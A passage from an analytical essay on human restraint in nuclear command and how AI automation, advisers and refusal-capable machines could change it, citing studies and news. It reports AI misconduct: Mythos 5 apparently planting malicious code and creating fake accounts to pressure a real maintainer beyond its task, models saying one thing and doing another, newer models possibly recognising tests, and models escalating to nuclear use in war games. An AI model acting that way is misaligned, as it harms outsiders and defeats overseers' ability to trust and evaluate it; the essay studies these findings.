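Sagan also asks what would have happened if a false alarm had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a political crisis. The first was a real possibility. On 14 March 1980, less than three months before the chip failed, the Soviet Union launched missiles from the Kuril Islands in a training exercise. Odom (1980) reported in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* that one missile's possible path included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. If the random twos had appeared that night, the satellites would have been showing real launches at the same time.

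### How much was luck

The political scientist Benoît Pelopidas argues that scholars and officials underestimate the role of luck. When a crisis ends without nuclear use, they assume somebody had it under control. Johnson (2023), in *Nuclear Brinkmanship in AI-Enabled Warfare*, describes a similar bias in leaders, who tend to overrate their control over events and underrate chance. Both would add that an organisation which mistakes luck for good management has no reason to change.

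If every case that ended well counted as luck, luck would explain all of them. A case should count only if a small change in something nobody controlled could plausibly have led to force. Several cases meet this test, including the blocked stairway in Ketov's account of B-59, the small number of missiles on Petrov's screen, and the alarming report that reached Perroots only in December. The Union of Concerned Scientists also points out that tensions were low in November 1979, so the staff were sceptical from the start. Chance could also help an attack go ahead, as when the clouds parted over Nagasaki.

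The best reply is that what looks like luck in one case may be ordinary reliability across many. It was not a fluke that staff recognised nonsense in June 1980, because a random fault is likely to produce nonsense and they had been trained to expect a pattern. The length of the record also limits how much luck we can assume. If the chance of nuclear use were 1 percent every year, the chance of getting through the 81 years since Nagasaki without it would be about 44 percent. At 5 percent a year, it would be under 2 percent. The record therefore counts against a very high constant risk, but it is compatible with a risk that most people would find intolerable. The risk has also not been constant, and a few bad weeks may account for much of it.

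### The cases by link

The five questions asked at the start can now be put to the main cases.

| Link and case | Authority | Belief | Act | Would force have followed? | Who else could stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding: Stimson and Kyoto, 1945 | Full, over targets | Bombing it would embitter Japan | Refused the target | Almost certainly, on Kyoto | Truman |
| Deciding: Truman, August 1945 | Full | More deaths were too horrible | Suspended a standing order | Not before the surrender | Marshall, Groves |
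| Deciding: Truman, custody and Korea | Full | Moral and practical doubts | Kept back nearly all the bombs | Unclear | The Joint Chiefs |
| Deciding: Kennedy, 1962 | Full | The missiles were real | Put off air strikes | Almost certainly, with conventional weapons | Khrushchev, by withdrawing |
| Assessing and deciding: Perroots and Minter, 1983 | Minter's, over the alert | Soviet forces were reacting to an exercise | Left the alert unchanged | A higher alert perhaps, war unknown | Leaders on both sides |
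| Assessing: American warning staff, 1979 and 1980 | None to launch | The data were false | Compared sensors | Unlikely | NORAD's commander, the president |
| Assessing: Petrov, 1983 | None to launch | The alarm was false | Reported his doubt | Unlikely | The General Staff |
| Transmitting: Soviet command centres, mid-1970s | An order to raise the alert | The order was a mistake | All but one ignored it | A higher alert, not a launch | Their superiors |
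| Executing: Savitsky and Arkhipov, 1962 | Savitsky's, if attacked | First war, then signalling | Did not fire | Disputed | Maslennikov, the torpedo crew |
| Executing: Bassett, 1962, unconfirmed | An apparently valid order | Probably an error | Asked again | Unknown | The major who sent it |
| Executing: *Bockscar* over Kokura, 1945 | A conditional order | The target was hidden | Did not drop | Yes, and it did at Nagasaki | Sweeney and Ashworth |

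On a simple count, political leaders have the best record of restraint. Force would almost certainly have followed in three cases, and in two of them a civilian with full authority said no. In the third, Kokura, the crew obeyed a rule about visibility. In the table's top four cases, people broadly accepted the facts in front of them and still held back, while in the other seven, restraint depended on what people could see or what they thought was happening.

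Two gaps in the evidence are good reasons not to treat the table as a ranking. Historians study false alarms that someone caught, because an uncaught one might have started a nuclear war that few people survived. The table also omits people who held the same posts and did not hold back, such as the Soviet generals who shot down the U-2 over Cuba. To compare the links, we would need to know how often people at each link had a chance to hold back and did not.

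Records from the warning system are a rare source of evidence about that larger number. From January 1979 to June 1980, by Hart and Goldwater's figures, American command posts held 3,850 conferences about possible missile launches or changes to the sensors. Only 147 of them dealt with a possible threat to North America. Four incidents went to a Threat Assessment Conference, and none went to the conference that includes the president. Most accounts cover only two of the four. One of the others began at four in the morning on 3 October 1979, when a falling rocket body registered on radar as a submarine's missile. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) reports that Odom wondered how to use his last four or five minutes.

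Witnesses also distort the count. Groves credited himself with stopping the third bomb, and Brown was praising a system he was responsible for. Some errors go in the opposite direction, since Arkhipov left his own part out of his account.

It is also difficult to divide the credit when several things would each have been enough. In August 1945, Truman's halt, Groves's hold on the core and the production schedule each stood in the way of a third bomb before the surrender. Removing any one of them would not have changed the outcome, so if we credit only what made a difference on its own, none of the three gets any credit. It would be absurd to conclude that the three together deserve none.

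Finally, refusals at the top are often too dull to become stories. The table has one row for Truman's repeated refusals to hand over the bombs, which The President and the Bomb recounts, and one row for a single night at Serpukhov-15. It doesn't include the quiet questioning of orders that McKeon described.

### What survives these faults

Biased selection of cases could make such behaviour look more common than it is, but the claim that no rank is a sufficient safeguard would still hold, because one failure at each rank is enough to support it. Nixon raised a nuclear alert to frighten Moscow, Soviet generals fired without permission, and Savitsky probably called for his nuclear torpedo.

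The case for an independent source of information also holds, whoever deserves the credit. We know what the staff compared and found during the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 from memos written within weeks and from inquiries by people who did not always agree. But a second source helps only when the error leaves it unaffected, and a real Soviet launch on the same night could have made it seem to confirm the false alarm.

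The argument that political leaders show restraint still holds for decisions made over days or longer, like those of Stimson, Truman and Kennedy. It does not extend to a warning of nuclear attack, because no American president appears to have faced one that the military believed.

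## What is lost and gained when machines carry out the orders

In 2017 Feaver told senators that a nuclear launch depends on people at every level doing what the president orders. If machines replace those people, an attack no longer needs the cooperation of anyone below the top of the chain. Torges argues that this removes a safeguard. A corrupted or unlawful order would pass down an automated chain without reaching anyone who might question it, so a single failure at the top could misdirect the whole force.

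Torges describes three ways this could happen. A foreign enemy could hack the system that issues the orders. An insider, possibly the leader, could use the force to stage a coup. Or the machines that break broad orders into narrow ones could make a catastrophic mistake or pursue goals that conflict with the government's. The danger begins long before an army is fully automated. It grows as fewer people and machines control a decisive share of the force, because a few links are much easier to subvert than a thousand.

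The nuclear record supports only part of this argument. Operators rarely, if ever, stopped an order that they accepted as genuine and correct. Petrov and the Soviet command centres of the mid-1970s caught errors, and engineers can automate some of that work, such as comparing one sensor with another. A coup, by contrast, needs thousands of soldiers to cooperate for days, often against people they recognise as their own. Obedient machines would remove that need. Torges's argument is therefore stronger for coups than for a nuclear launch, which already needs only a few people who know very little about the order.

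### Three safeguards from nuclear command

Nuclear states have long had to protect overwhelming force that a few people control, and Torges proposes adapting their safeguards to military AI.

*Integrity of command* means that the force acts only on genuine orders. It relies on cryptographic authentication, which proves who sent a message, and on making the systems that carry the message hard to attack. The code on the president's "biscuit" likewise proves who gave the order.

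*Containment* limits the damage when an enemy takes over one link or the link malfunctions. Designers can restrict how much of the force any one person or machine controls, and avoid giving every unit the same weakness. For example, an air force might run two drone fleets on unrelated software so that one hack could not capture both.

*Soundness of command* is a check on the order itself. Either more than one party must agree before the force can act, or subordinates can refuse on narrow grounds such as illegality.

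Torges expects armed forces to invest willingly in integrity and containment because both protect a commander's control from other people, whereas soundness constrains the commander, who usually has to approve it. This fits American nuclear history quite well, since the United States has elaborate codes and locks but gives nobody a veto over the president. But commanders do not always welcome devices that protect their control, and the Joint Chiefs at first resisted coded locks.

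Integrity without soundness could make some dangers worse. Authentication would stop a hacker's forged order, but it would also help a reckless president's genuine order get through. Nixon's nuclear alert of 1969 would have passed any test of authenticity because it came from the proper authority.

### What machines would do better

People in the chain of command have also added to the danger. Savitsky probably called for his nuclear torpedo after hours of heat, bad air and explosions. Generals Grechko and Garbuz shot down an American plane without permission because they could not reach their superior. As Torges acknowledges, a machine does not tire or freeze. A machine that could fire only with a code from Moscow would not have shot down the plane.

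This advantage applies to unauthorised force, but not to mistaken orders that were authorised. If Bordne's story about Okinawa is true, Captain Bassett thought something was wrong even though the codes matched, while a machine that checked only the codes would have launched.

Automation could also help a leader who wants to hold back. In 1945 Stimson's decision to spare Kyoto had not reached the air force on Okinawa, and after Truman halted the atomic bombing, his generals kept preparing for the next attack. With an automated force, one message could remove a city from every target list within seconds. If political leaders are the main source of restraint, as they were in the Korean War and the Cuban missile crisis, a force that obeys them exactly might be safer than one whose officers act on their own judgment.

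But the message has to arrive. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a policy paper urging Congress to require human involvement in lethal decisions, points out that autonomy is especially useful where communications are cut. No person can step in there, so designers must decide in advance whether a drone that receives no signal carries on, as the bomber crews did under the July 1945 order, or stops until it receives fresh consent, as Marshall's note of 10 August required. An enemy could stop the second kind of drone by jamming its radio, so commanders will be tempted to choose the first.

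A similar choice could arise with nuclear weapons. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, Pranay Vaddi, a former arms control official at the National Security Council, imagines a president approving "option 1A" against China's nuclear forces. Autonomous systems already in the region would then find and attack their targets without further approval. The president's approval would become a standing order, which somebody would have to cancel to prevent later strikes. No American nuclear delivery system works this way, and Vaddi is looking about 30 years ahead. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official in the same conversation, thinks some delegation is inevitable once nuclear war has begun, but he would still rule out fully autonomous nuclear weapons for the foreseeable future.

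### How many refusals an order must survive

A simple example shows how people in the chain can stop a bad order. Suppose the order has to pass through five people in turn, and each has a 20 percent chance of refusing it, whatever the others do. The order gets through only if all five go along, which has a probability of 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent. If automation leaves only two people, the probability rises to 0.8², or 64 percent.

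Suppose five copies of one AI model replace the five people, and each copy also refuses 20 percent of bad orders. If the copies always agree, an order that passes the first copy passes them all. A bad order then has an 80 percent chance of getting through, the same as with a single check.

People also refuse valid orders by mistake. If each of the five wrongly refuses 2 percent of valid orders, the chance that all five carry out a valid order is 0.98 to the fifth power, or about 90 percent, so nearly one valid order in ten fails.

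| Chain | Bad orders that get through | Valid orders that fail |
|---|---|---|
| Five people, deciding independently | 33% | 10% |
| Two people, deciding independently | 64% | 4% |
| Five copies of one model that always agree | 80% | 2% |

The probabilities are invented, but they show why a commander might prefer the machines. Given 1,000 orders, one of them bad, the five people would block about 96 valid orders and have a two-in-three chance of stopping the bad one. No army could fight a battle with that many valid orders blocked. Blocking a valid order does much less harm when the order is for a nuclear first strike with no deadline, because balking may mean only that an officer telephones to ask for an explanation.

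How much protection a person provides against a bad order also depends on their place in the chain of command. In an American missile squadron, two of the five crews are enough to launch. If each crew independently refused a bad order with probability 0.2, the launch would still go ahead more than 99 percent of the time, because at least four crews would have to refuse to prevent it. Replacing those crews with machines would therefore remove very little protection, while replacing a senior officer whose agreement is needed before the order goes out could remove far more.

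The example assumes that the five officers decide independently, so it probably overstates how often they would stop a bad order. Officers are unlikely to decide independently because they share training and loyalties, and because the Air Force removed one of them, Major Hering, for a question he asked. If the five acted as one in half of all cases and independently in the rest, a bad order would get through about 56 percent of the time.

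Machines might refuse bad orders more often than people do. A single model that stopped 95 percent of bad orders would do better than all five people. But every copy would share its failures, and an insider with access to one copy could try different wordings until an order passed. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, call this kind of dependence "algorithmic monoculture" and argue that it removes the differences in thinking that let people notice what a shared model misses.

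### How automatic was Perimeter?

The Soviet Union automated part of its nuclear chain of command with Perimeter, known in the West as the Dead Hand, to ensure retaliation even if an American strike killed the leadership. According to Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Perimeter monitored Soviet territory for a nuclear attack and checked whether it could communicate with the top leaders. If it could not reach them, it passed launch authority to a lower-level official operating the system. The process they describe is less automatic than Johnson's description of Perimeter as an automated launch system, which suggests that the machine itself would have fired.

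The system in this description was predelegation with an automatic trigger. The machine determined who had authority, but a person still decided whether to use it. This closely resembles Podvig's account of Soviet procedure, in which the reserve command post could order a launch only after the leadership had sent the preliminary command. If Podvig was describing the same arrangement, people also decided when to switch the system on.

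The official at the end of this process would have had the authority and means to retaliate, apparent proof of an attack, and nobody left to consult. A refusal might have prevented a retaliation that could no longer save the country. But the official would have known almost nothing about who had attacked or why. No such case has ever occurred, and Petrov's example is little help because he doubted that there was an attack.

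Perimeter may have made restraint easier at the top. A Soviet leader who trusted it had less reason to launch on an uncertain warning, since waiting would not have let the Americans escape retaliation. But both of its conditions could have been met without an attack. A nuclear accident near Moscow, for example, might have looked like an attack and cut off the leadership at the same time.

According to Johnson, some media reports claim that Perimeter now uses AI. Such a change would matter most if software had replaced the official at the end, but the claim alone does not establish that it has.

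### Threats that nobody can take back

A government might deliberately remove the last person to make its threats more frightening. A threat to start a nuclear war against a country that can retaliate is hard to believe, because carrying it out would be suicidal. Johnson sets out an argument, going back to Schelling, that an automatic device solves this problem. The leader would no longer need the will to carry out the threat, because a certain enemy action would trigger the weapons. An enemy that knew this would gain nothing by testing the leader's nerve.

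The same device would also remove the leader's chance to reconsider. If it had been in place during the Cuban crisis and had treated the loss of the U-2 as a trigger, Kennedy could not have put off the attack. Johnson adds that an enemy could tamper with the device's data, or a third party could stage a false attack to set it off.

Schwartz and Horowitz tested whether such threats would work. They surveyed more than 100 serving members of the British parliament and more than 1,000 members of the public. All read that in 2030 Russia had invaded Estonia and threatened to use at least one nuclear weapon against NATO if it intervened. Some read that people would control the launch, and others that an automated system would attack if Russian sensors detected NATO forces intervening.

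Members of the public were over 13 percentage points more likely to believe the automated threat. The parliamentarians did not, on average, find it more believable, but they were nine points more likely to support backing down. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the parliamentarians may have been less sure of their estimates when facing an unfamiliar machine that nobody could bargain with.

That explanation is plausible, but the parliamentary result is weak evidence for it. If about half of the members read each version, the nine-point gap is roughly five people, so chance could explain much of it. The result from the public is more reliable, but the public would not make the decision.

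Respondents also knew that the automated system existed. Russia would be unlikely to share the software, so a real government would have to rely on spies or take Russia's word for it, and Russia could be bluffing. Schwartz and Horowitz think even a modest chance that the claim was true might influence a decision. They recommend a binding international agreement against automated launch, though they accept that verifying compliance might be impossible.

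### Building a machine that refuses

Torges's third safeguard raises the possibility that machines need not obey every order. Engineers could build a machine to refuse orders on narrow grounds such as illegality, much as the law requires officers to do. The machine would have no career or pension to lose, and a superior could not intimidate it. Its owners could also test it on thousands of hypothetical orders before arming it, which is impossible with a general.

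Such a machine would need facts as well as rules. To judge whether an attack is proportionate, it would need information about who is in the building and what the attack would achieve. If faulty intelligence listed the victims as soldiers, it would approve a massacre. A rule to refuse only manifestly unlawful orders would be easier to apply, but it would allow most nuclear orders, as it would if a human officer applied it.

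Dividing up an order can also hide its purpose. An order to seize a parliament is plainly suspicious, but after several machines have broken it down, one drone may be told only to watch a bridge and another only to jam a radio frequency. Neither instruction is unlawful on its face. A legal check at the bottom of the chain would miss the crime, so designers would have to put one where the order is still whole.

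A leader who wants to launch an unlawful attack could first order engineers to remove the software's legal check. Requiring a second institution to approve any change to the software would make this harder, but the leader would have to agree to this constraint in advance.

### A supplier's limits

A company that sells AI to the armed forces can also try to restrict its use. Anthropic's terms prohibited the use of its Claude models for "lethal autonomous warfare" and for mass surveillance of Americans. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026), which draws on the court's opinion, reports that in January 2026 Hegseth told the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept a similar term. The company refused on 26 February, and on 3 March Hegseth formally declared Claude a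 supply chain risk. Three days later the Pentagon ordered Claude's removal within 180 days.

Anthropic objected to autonomous weapons on the grounds that AI is not yet reliable enough for them, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). McGuire told ChinaTalk that this position leaves room for fully autonomous weapons later, which he thinks the United States will probably need.

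The courts disagreed about the punishment. In August Judge Rita Lin struck down a parallel designation under a different law, calling it unlawful retaliation (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September, however, an appeals court in Washington upheld Hegseth's main designation two to one. The majority accepted his concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during important operations. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, saying the law did not treat a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk (ABC News, 2026, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*).

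Anthropic asked the court to reconsider, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). In November, Morse (2026) thought the full court would probably rehear the case (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

The majority's concern is a new form of the always/never dilemma, because a restriction that stops a wrongful attack might also stop a justified one at a bad moment. There is also a democratic objection, since voters did not choose Anthropic's managers, and a private veto over military operations is hard to defend if the government is acting lawfully. But "any lawful use" leaves the government to judge what is lawful, and the Pentagon can at least plan around a restriction stated openly in a contract.

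If a supplier refuses, the Pentagon can look for another, just as a president can replace a general who refuses. The supplier's refusal may cause delay and publicity, but it protects against autonomous weapons only if other capable suppliers refuse too. Unlike a general, the supplier also decides months or years before anyone gives a particular order.

### When a model's answers and actions differ

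Before relying on a machine to refuse, the armed forces would want to know that it would refuse in practice. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported in October 2026 that asking the machine is not enough. AISI had been investigating an incident it identified in July, after giving Anthropic's Mythos 5 a hacking exercise against a simulated network, with access to the real internet. The model tried to plant malicious code in a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs.

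AISI then recreated the situation in a simulation, described in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). The researchers added evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise to the summary the model used to keep track of its work. When asked directly about the attack, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that it would be harmful and out of bounds after about four additions on average. But when the researchers let the model continue instead, it carried on with the attack in every run, even with 16 additions.

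An explicit prohibition worked much better. When the summary also told the model not to attack, it attacked in only three of 25 runs. That is encouraging for designers who want machines to follow a few clear rules, but a 12 percent failure rate would be intolerable for a weapon. The prohibition was in the model's working notes, and Järviniemi and colleagues point out that such limits would often be in the main instructions, where a model might follow them more reliably.

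Six of the seven models compared, from Anthropic and OpenAI, often attacked in situations where they answered that attacking would harm real people. The result depends partly on the wording of the question. When the question was simply whether the maintainer was real, only three models showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions. Checks bought from two companies may be less independent than they seem, because the companies' models can share a fault.

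Like Kehler and Hyten's assurances, a model's answer to a hypothetical question is only a forecast of what it would do, and here the forecast was often wrong. But models are easier to test than generals. In a wider set of 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 percent of runs, while several newer Anthropic models did so in 1 percent or less.

But those newer models also suspected more often that their conduct was being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues cannot say how much of the improvement comes from better behaviour and how much from recognising the test, a problem that launch drills for human crews share.

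This evidence doesn't show how often a military system would disobey. AISI tested general-purpose models on hacking tasks with their cyber safeguards off, and a drone may run on much narrower software. Also, no one ordered Mythos 5 to attack the maintainer. It went beyond its task to complete it, which is closer to firing without authority than to obeying an unlawful order. The finding therefore weakens the claim that machines stay within their authority, at least for machines that plan how to reach a goal, as opposed to fixed devices that fire only when they receive a valid code.

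### Teams made from one model

Armed forces would probably use many machines together, and a group can behave worse than its members. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single AI agents with teams whose agents all ran on the same Claude model. In one task, the agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 a patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to put either safety or cost first.

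Each team had a manager that divided the work among eight coders. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the team's program detected sepsis at a rate about 59 percentage points below that of the single agent's program. On a different task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, the same model's team did only three points worse. A model's behaviour on its own, or in one kind of team, was therefore a poor guide to its behaviour in another kind of team.

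In the sepsis task, Srinivasan and colleagues traced most of the gap to diffused responsibility. Agents in a team were less likely to test the finished program on real patient data, and less likely to fix a danger they found outside their assigned part. Controlling for whether agents tested the program, discovered the danger and tried to fix it reduced the gap by 84 percent. Diffused responsibility explained the results of the news task less well.

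The example in which five copies let through 80 percent of bad orders assumes that each copy is as likely to object in a group as it would be alone. If being one of many makes a copy less likely to object, more than 80 percent could get through.

Having the agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when they had instructions to look for safety problems. The most reliable remedy combined a written statement of the safety requirements with a "safety lead", an agent responsible for the whole result and free to change any part of it.

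The study tested one company's models on civilian tasks, and no agent received an unlawful order, so the size of the effect could be different in a drone swarm. But the division of labour is similar, with each machine working on a part of the task whose purpose it may never check. The study gives a practical reason to assign a person or a machine to examine the whole operation.

Giving that job to a machine with control over every unit would conflict with Torges's principle of containment, because anyone who captured the machine would control the entire force. A safer version could halt an operation but not start or redirect one. An enemy who captured it could halt the force's operations, which might cause the force to lose a battle, but could not turn its weapons on anyone.

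## Whether people can still judge when AI supplies the picture

A person who can halt an operation must still notice that something is wrong. In the false alarms of 1979 and 1980, American staff noticed because they could compare the warnings with data straight from the sensors. If software has already sorted and interpreted the data, the person deciding may see only its conclusion. Keating argues that keeping a human "in the loop" then offers little protection, because someone who trusts a false picture will make the wrong decision on their own.

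### The false report about a Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The military began planning to intercept the ship. On 18 September, CNN revealed that the intelligence was false and that an analyst had produced it with AI (Lillis and Cohen, 2026, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*).

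*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) describes how the analyst, who worked for Special Operations Command Pacific, used AI twice. The analyst first asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, which circulated within the military. Two of CNN's four sources said that armed personnel were preparing to board the ship, and aircraft were already in the air.

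Officials stopped the operation after they went back to the underlying intelligence. Raw Story's *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'* (2026) quotes CNN as reporting that they did so "only just before the planned operation" and found that AI had helped to generate the report. CNN's sources did not name these officials, and Keating notes that we don't know how they discovered the error. The error began at the assessing link and reached the people about to carry out the operation before anyone caught it.

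A boarding would probably have followed if nobody had looked again, since the people and aircraft were getting into place. One source told CNN that the episode "almost started a war", but war is much less certain because China could have responded to a boarding in many ways short of fighting. The whole account rests on anonymous sources, and CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying. Three senior Democratic senators have asked for inspectors general to investigate. In their letter, quoted in IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026), they wrote more cautiously of "potential AI-hallucination", meaning that the software may have made something up.

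The case partly contradicts the claim that human decision-makers are no safeguard, because people did catch the error. But they caught it by redoing the assessment rather than by approving or rejecting the finished report. A commander who read only the report would have seen a familiar kind of document describing a serious threat.

The chatbot also removed the kind of protection that independent sensors provide in missile warning. The ship report drew on two kinds of intelligence, but the same chatbot interpreted both. A reader could easily have thought that two sources agreed, when a single mistake by the chatbot could have produced the whole finding.

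### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It can lead a person to follow bad advice from the machine, or to miss a problem because the machine did not flag it.

Keating calls the ship report a textbook example. That may be true of the analyst, although nobody has published what checks the analyst made. It doesn't explain why everyone else believed the report. If they didn't know AI had produced it, they were trusting a colleague and a standard format, so a warning to be sceptical of AI would not have helped them. Jacquelyn Schneider, a Stanford researcher and former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that there have always been bad intelligence officers who didn't question where their data came from. She thinks AI makes it much easier to be confident while seeing less of the source.

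Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested automation bias in a military setting in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). They asked about 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Some participants received advice, described as coming from a human analyst or an AI system, and could then change their answers. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and the bias levelled off among those who knew the most.

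This pattern suggests that brief training could make matters worse, by making people familiar enough with a system to trust it but not enough to recognise its mistakes. The Pentagon is giving AI tools to three million personnel, many of whom may be in that middle group. But Horowitz and Kahn did not choose who knew more about AI, so those who did may have differed in other ways. Their participants were also members of the public with no lives at stake, so a trained air-defence crew might do better or worse.

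According to Defense One (2026), researchers at Wharton found that people using large language models, the technology behind chatbots, spend less and less time checking the results. They relied on the AI's judgment even when they knew it was mistaken, which the researchers call "cognitive surrender". A Princeton paper reported that the flattering way chatbots talk to users gives them false confidence and keeps them within their existing views. An analyst who suspects a ship of smuggling and asks a chatbot to examine its manifest could become falsely confident in that suspicion.

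Military staff show signs of the same problem. Keating cites an investigation by *+972 Magazine* into Lavender, an Israeli system that proposed people to bomb in Gaza. Personnel often acted as a "rubber stamp" for its choices, despite evidence that it was wrong as much as 10 percent of the time.

Human approval prevents few mistakes if the reviewer only glances at most recommendations. Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations, 100 of them wrong. A reviewer properly examines one in five and catches half the mistakes among those. The reviewer stops 10 wrong recommendations and approves the other 90. Telling the reviewer to be more careful would help, but nine in ten recommendations are correct, so careful checking usually finds nothing wrong and starts to seem like a waste of time.

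### What the models choose in a simulated crisis

A language model that helps advise a leader may influence which options the leader sees and how attractive they look. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, but that promise doesn't cover the advice leaders receive. Researchers have therefore studied what models recommend, starting with Rivera and colleagues, who found in 2024 that several models tended to escalate in simple war games.

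In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers through whole crises. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games, including one for each model against a copy of itself. On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then privately chose an action, which could differ from the one it had announced. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. To simulate accidents, the program occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more violent one and told only that model.

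Payne ranked the options on a ladder and counted how often each model reached certain rungs. The percentages below are shares of each model's games.

| Model | Reached the rung for battlefield nuclear use, or higher | Reached the rung for threatening all-out nuclear attack, or higher | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
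| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars happened because the program added an accident to a less extreme choice. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately, and it did so in one game. Accidents may have raised some of the other figures too. The ladder also ranks threatening an all-out attack above using battlefield weapons, so a model could pass the first rung in the table just by making a threat.

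Time pressure seemed to make a large difference. GPT-5.2 passed the battlefield rung in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. It won none of the games without a deadline and 75 percent of those with one. Payne concludes that a model that looks cautious under some conditions may be dangerous under others. But he built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so he can't fully separate their effect from that of the rest of the story.

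The models were also poor at predicting such a change. In one game, Claude was close to victory on turn 11 of 12 and took GPT-5.2's earlier restraint as a sign of weakening resolve. It predicted that GPT-5.2 would make a nuclear demonstration, but GPT-5.2 threatened an all-out strike and won. A leader who relied on that forecast would have been misled at a decisive point. In another game, Claude wrote that it might be underestimating the risks of escalation, then escalated sharply on the same turn, so an AI adviser that acknowledges the risks may still recommend escalation.

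In every game, the models could choose from 30 options, eight of them conciliatory, but no model ever chose even a minimal concession. The mildest action any model took was a return to the starting position, which accounted for 6.9 percent of all actions. Advice drawn from these models might have left out the kind of mutual concessions that ended the Cuban missile crisis.

### Asking the same question five times

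*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) studied single recommendations instead of long games. International relations experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation in a crisis and the rest about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The researchers varied which country was deciding and whether the text included sentences that raised the stakes. They gave each version to eight American and Chinese models five times, with the answers in random order, and collected about 380,000 responses.

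In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend no escalation, a conventional threat or attack, or a nuclear threat or attack. The share of answers that recommended a nuclear option ranged from 8 percent for ERNIE to 23 percent for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these answers recommended threats. Every model recommended a nuclear attack in less than 2 percent of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did.

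GPT-5.2 took part in both studies, so a difference in models can't fully explain the gap between their results. Part of the gap comes from counting whole games in one study and single answers in the other. If a model chose nuclear use on 2 percent of turns, it would do so at least once in about 20 percent of 11-turn games, since 1 − 0.98¹¹ is 0.20. But GPT-5.2 passed the battlefield rung in every game with a deadline, and those games averaged about 11 turns, so their length alone doesn't explain the gap. The threats counted above that rung probably account for some of the rest, and the experience of losing, which a single question can't reproduce, might too.

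The most worrying result for a person receiving advice is how often the answers changed. All five runs agreed on only 43 percent of the escalation questions. On 24 percent, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An officer who asked once would see one confident recommendation, with no sign that asking again might produce the opposite. Consistency doesn't guarantee caution, however, since Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the most consistent answers to the escalation questions and also recommended nuclear use more often than any other model.

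Across all the models, nuclear options made up 31 percent of recommendations to North Korea and 10 percent of those to the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this a bias, since some countries do threaten to use nuclear weapons early, and the models sometimes mentioned actual policies such as China's pledge not to use them first. Sentences suggesting that the nation's survival was at stake and that a strategic nuclear strike was possible raised the nuclear share significantly for three models, by 4 to 8 percentage points.

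The format limited the models to a list of options, so they could not consult an ally, signal privately to the enemy, or ask for more information, which Kehler said an officer should do first. When the researchers added "None of the above" to a sample of the escalation questions, the models chose it 19 percent of the time. Most of the alternatives they proposed were close to an option already on the list, often with conditions attached.

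### Are people more careful?

Neither study put human players through the same scenarios as the models. Payne's models look reckless beside the cautious officials in Pauly's war games, but those officials argued in teams and had no final turn on which they would lose. Weiner and Kütt's participants did face a deadline and mostly chose to escalate, so time pressure may push people and models in the same direction.

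The closest comparison is a 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues, who gave models and national security experts the same scenario of a crisis between the United States and China. According to Payne, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and highly sensitive to the scenario's framing. Jensen and colleagues say only that the models *can* be more aggressive, and add that the game had no nuclear options. The study supports caution about using models as advisers in a crisis, but it can't establish that experts would be less willing than models to use nuclear weapons.

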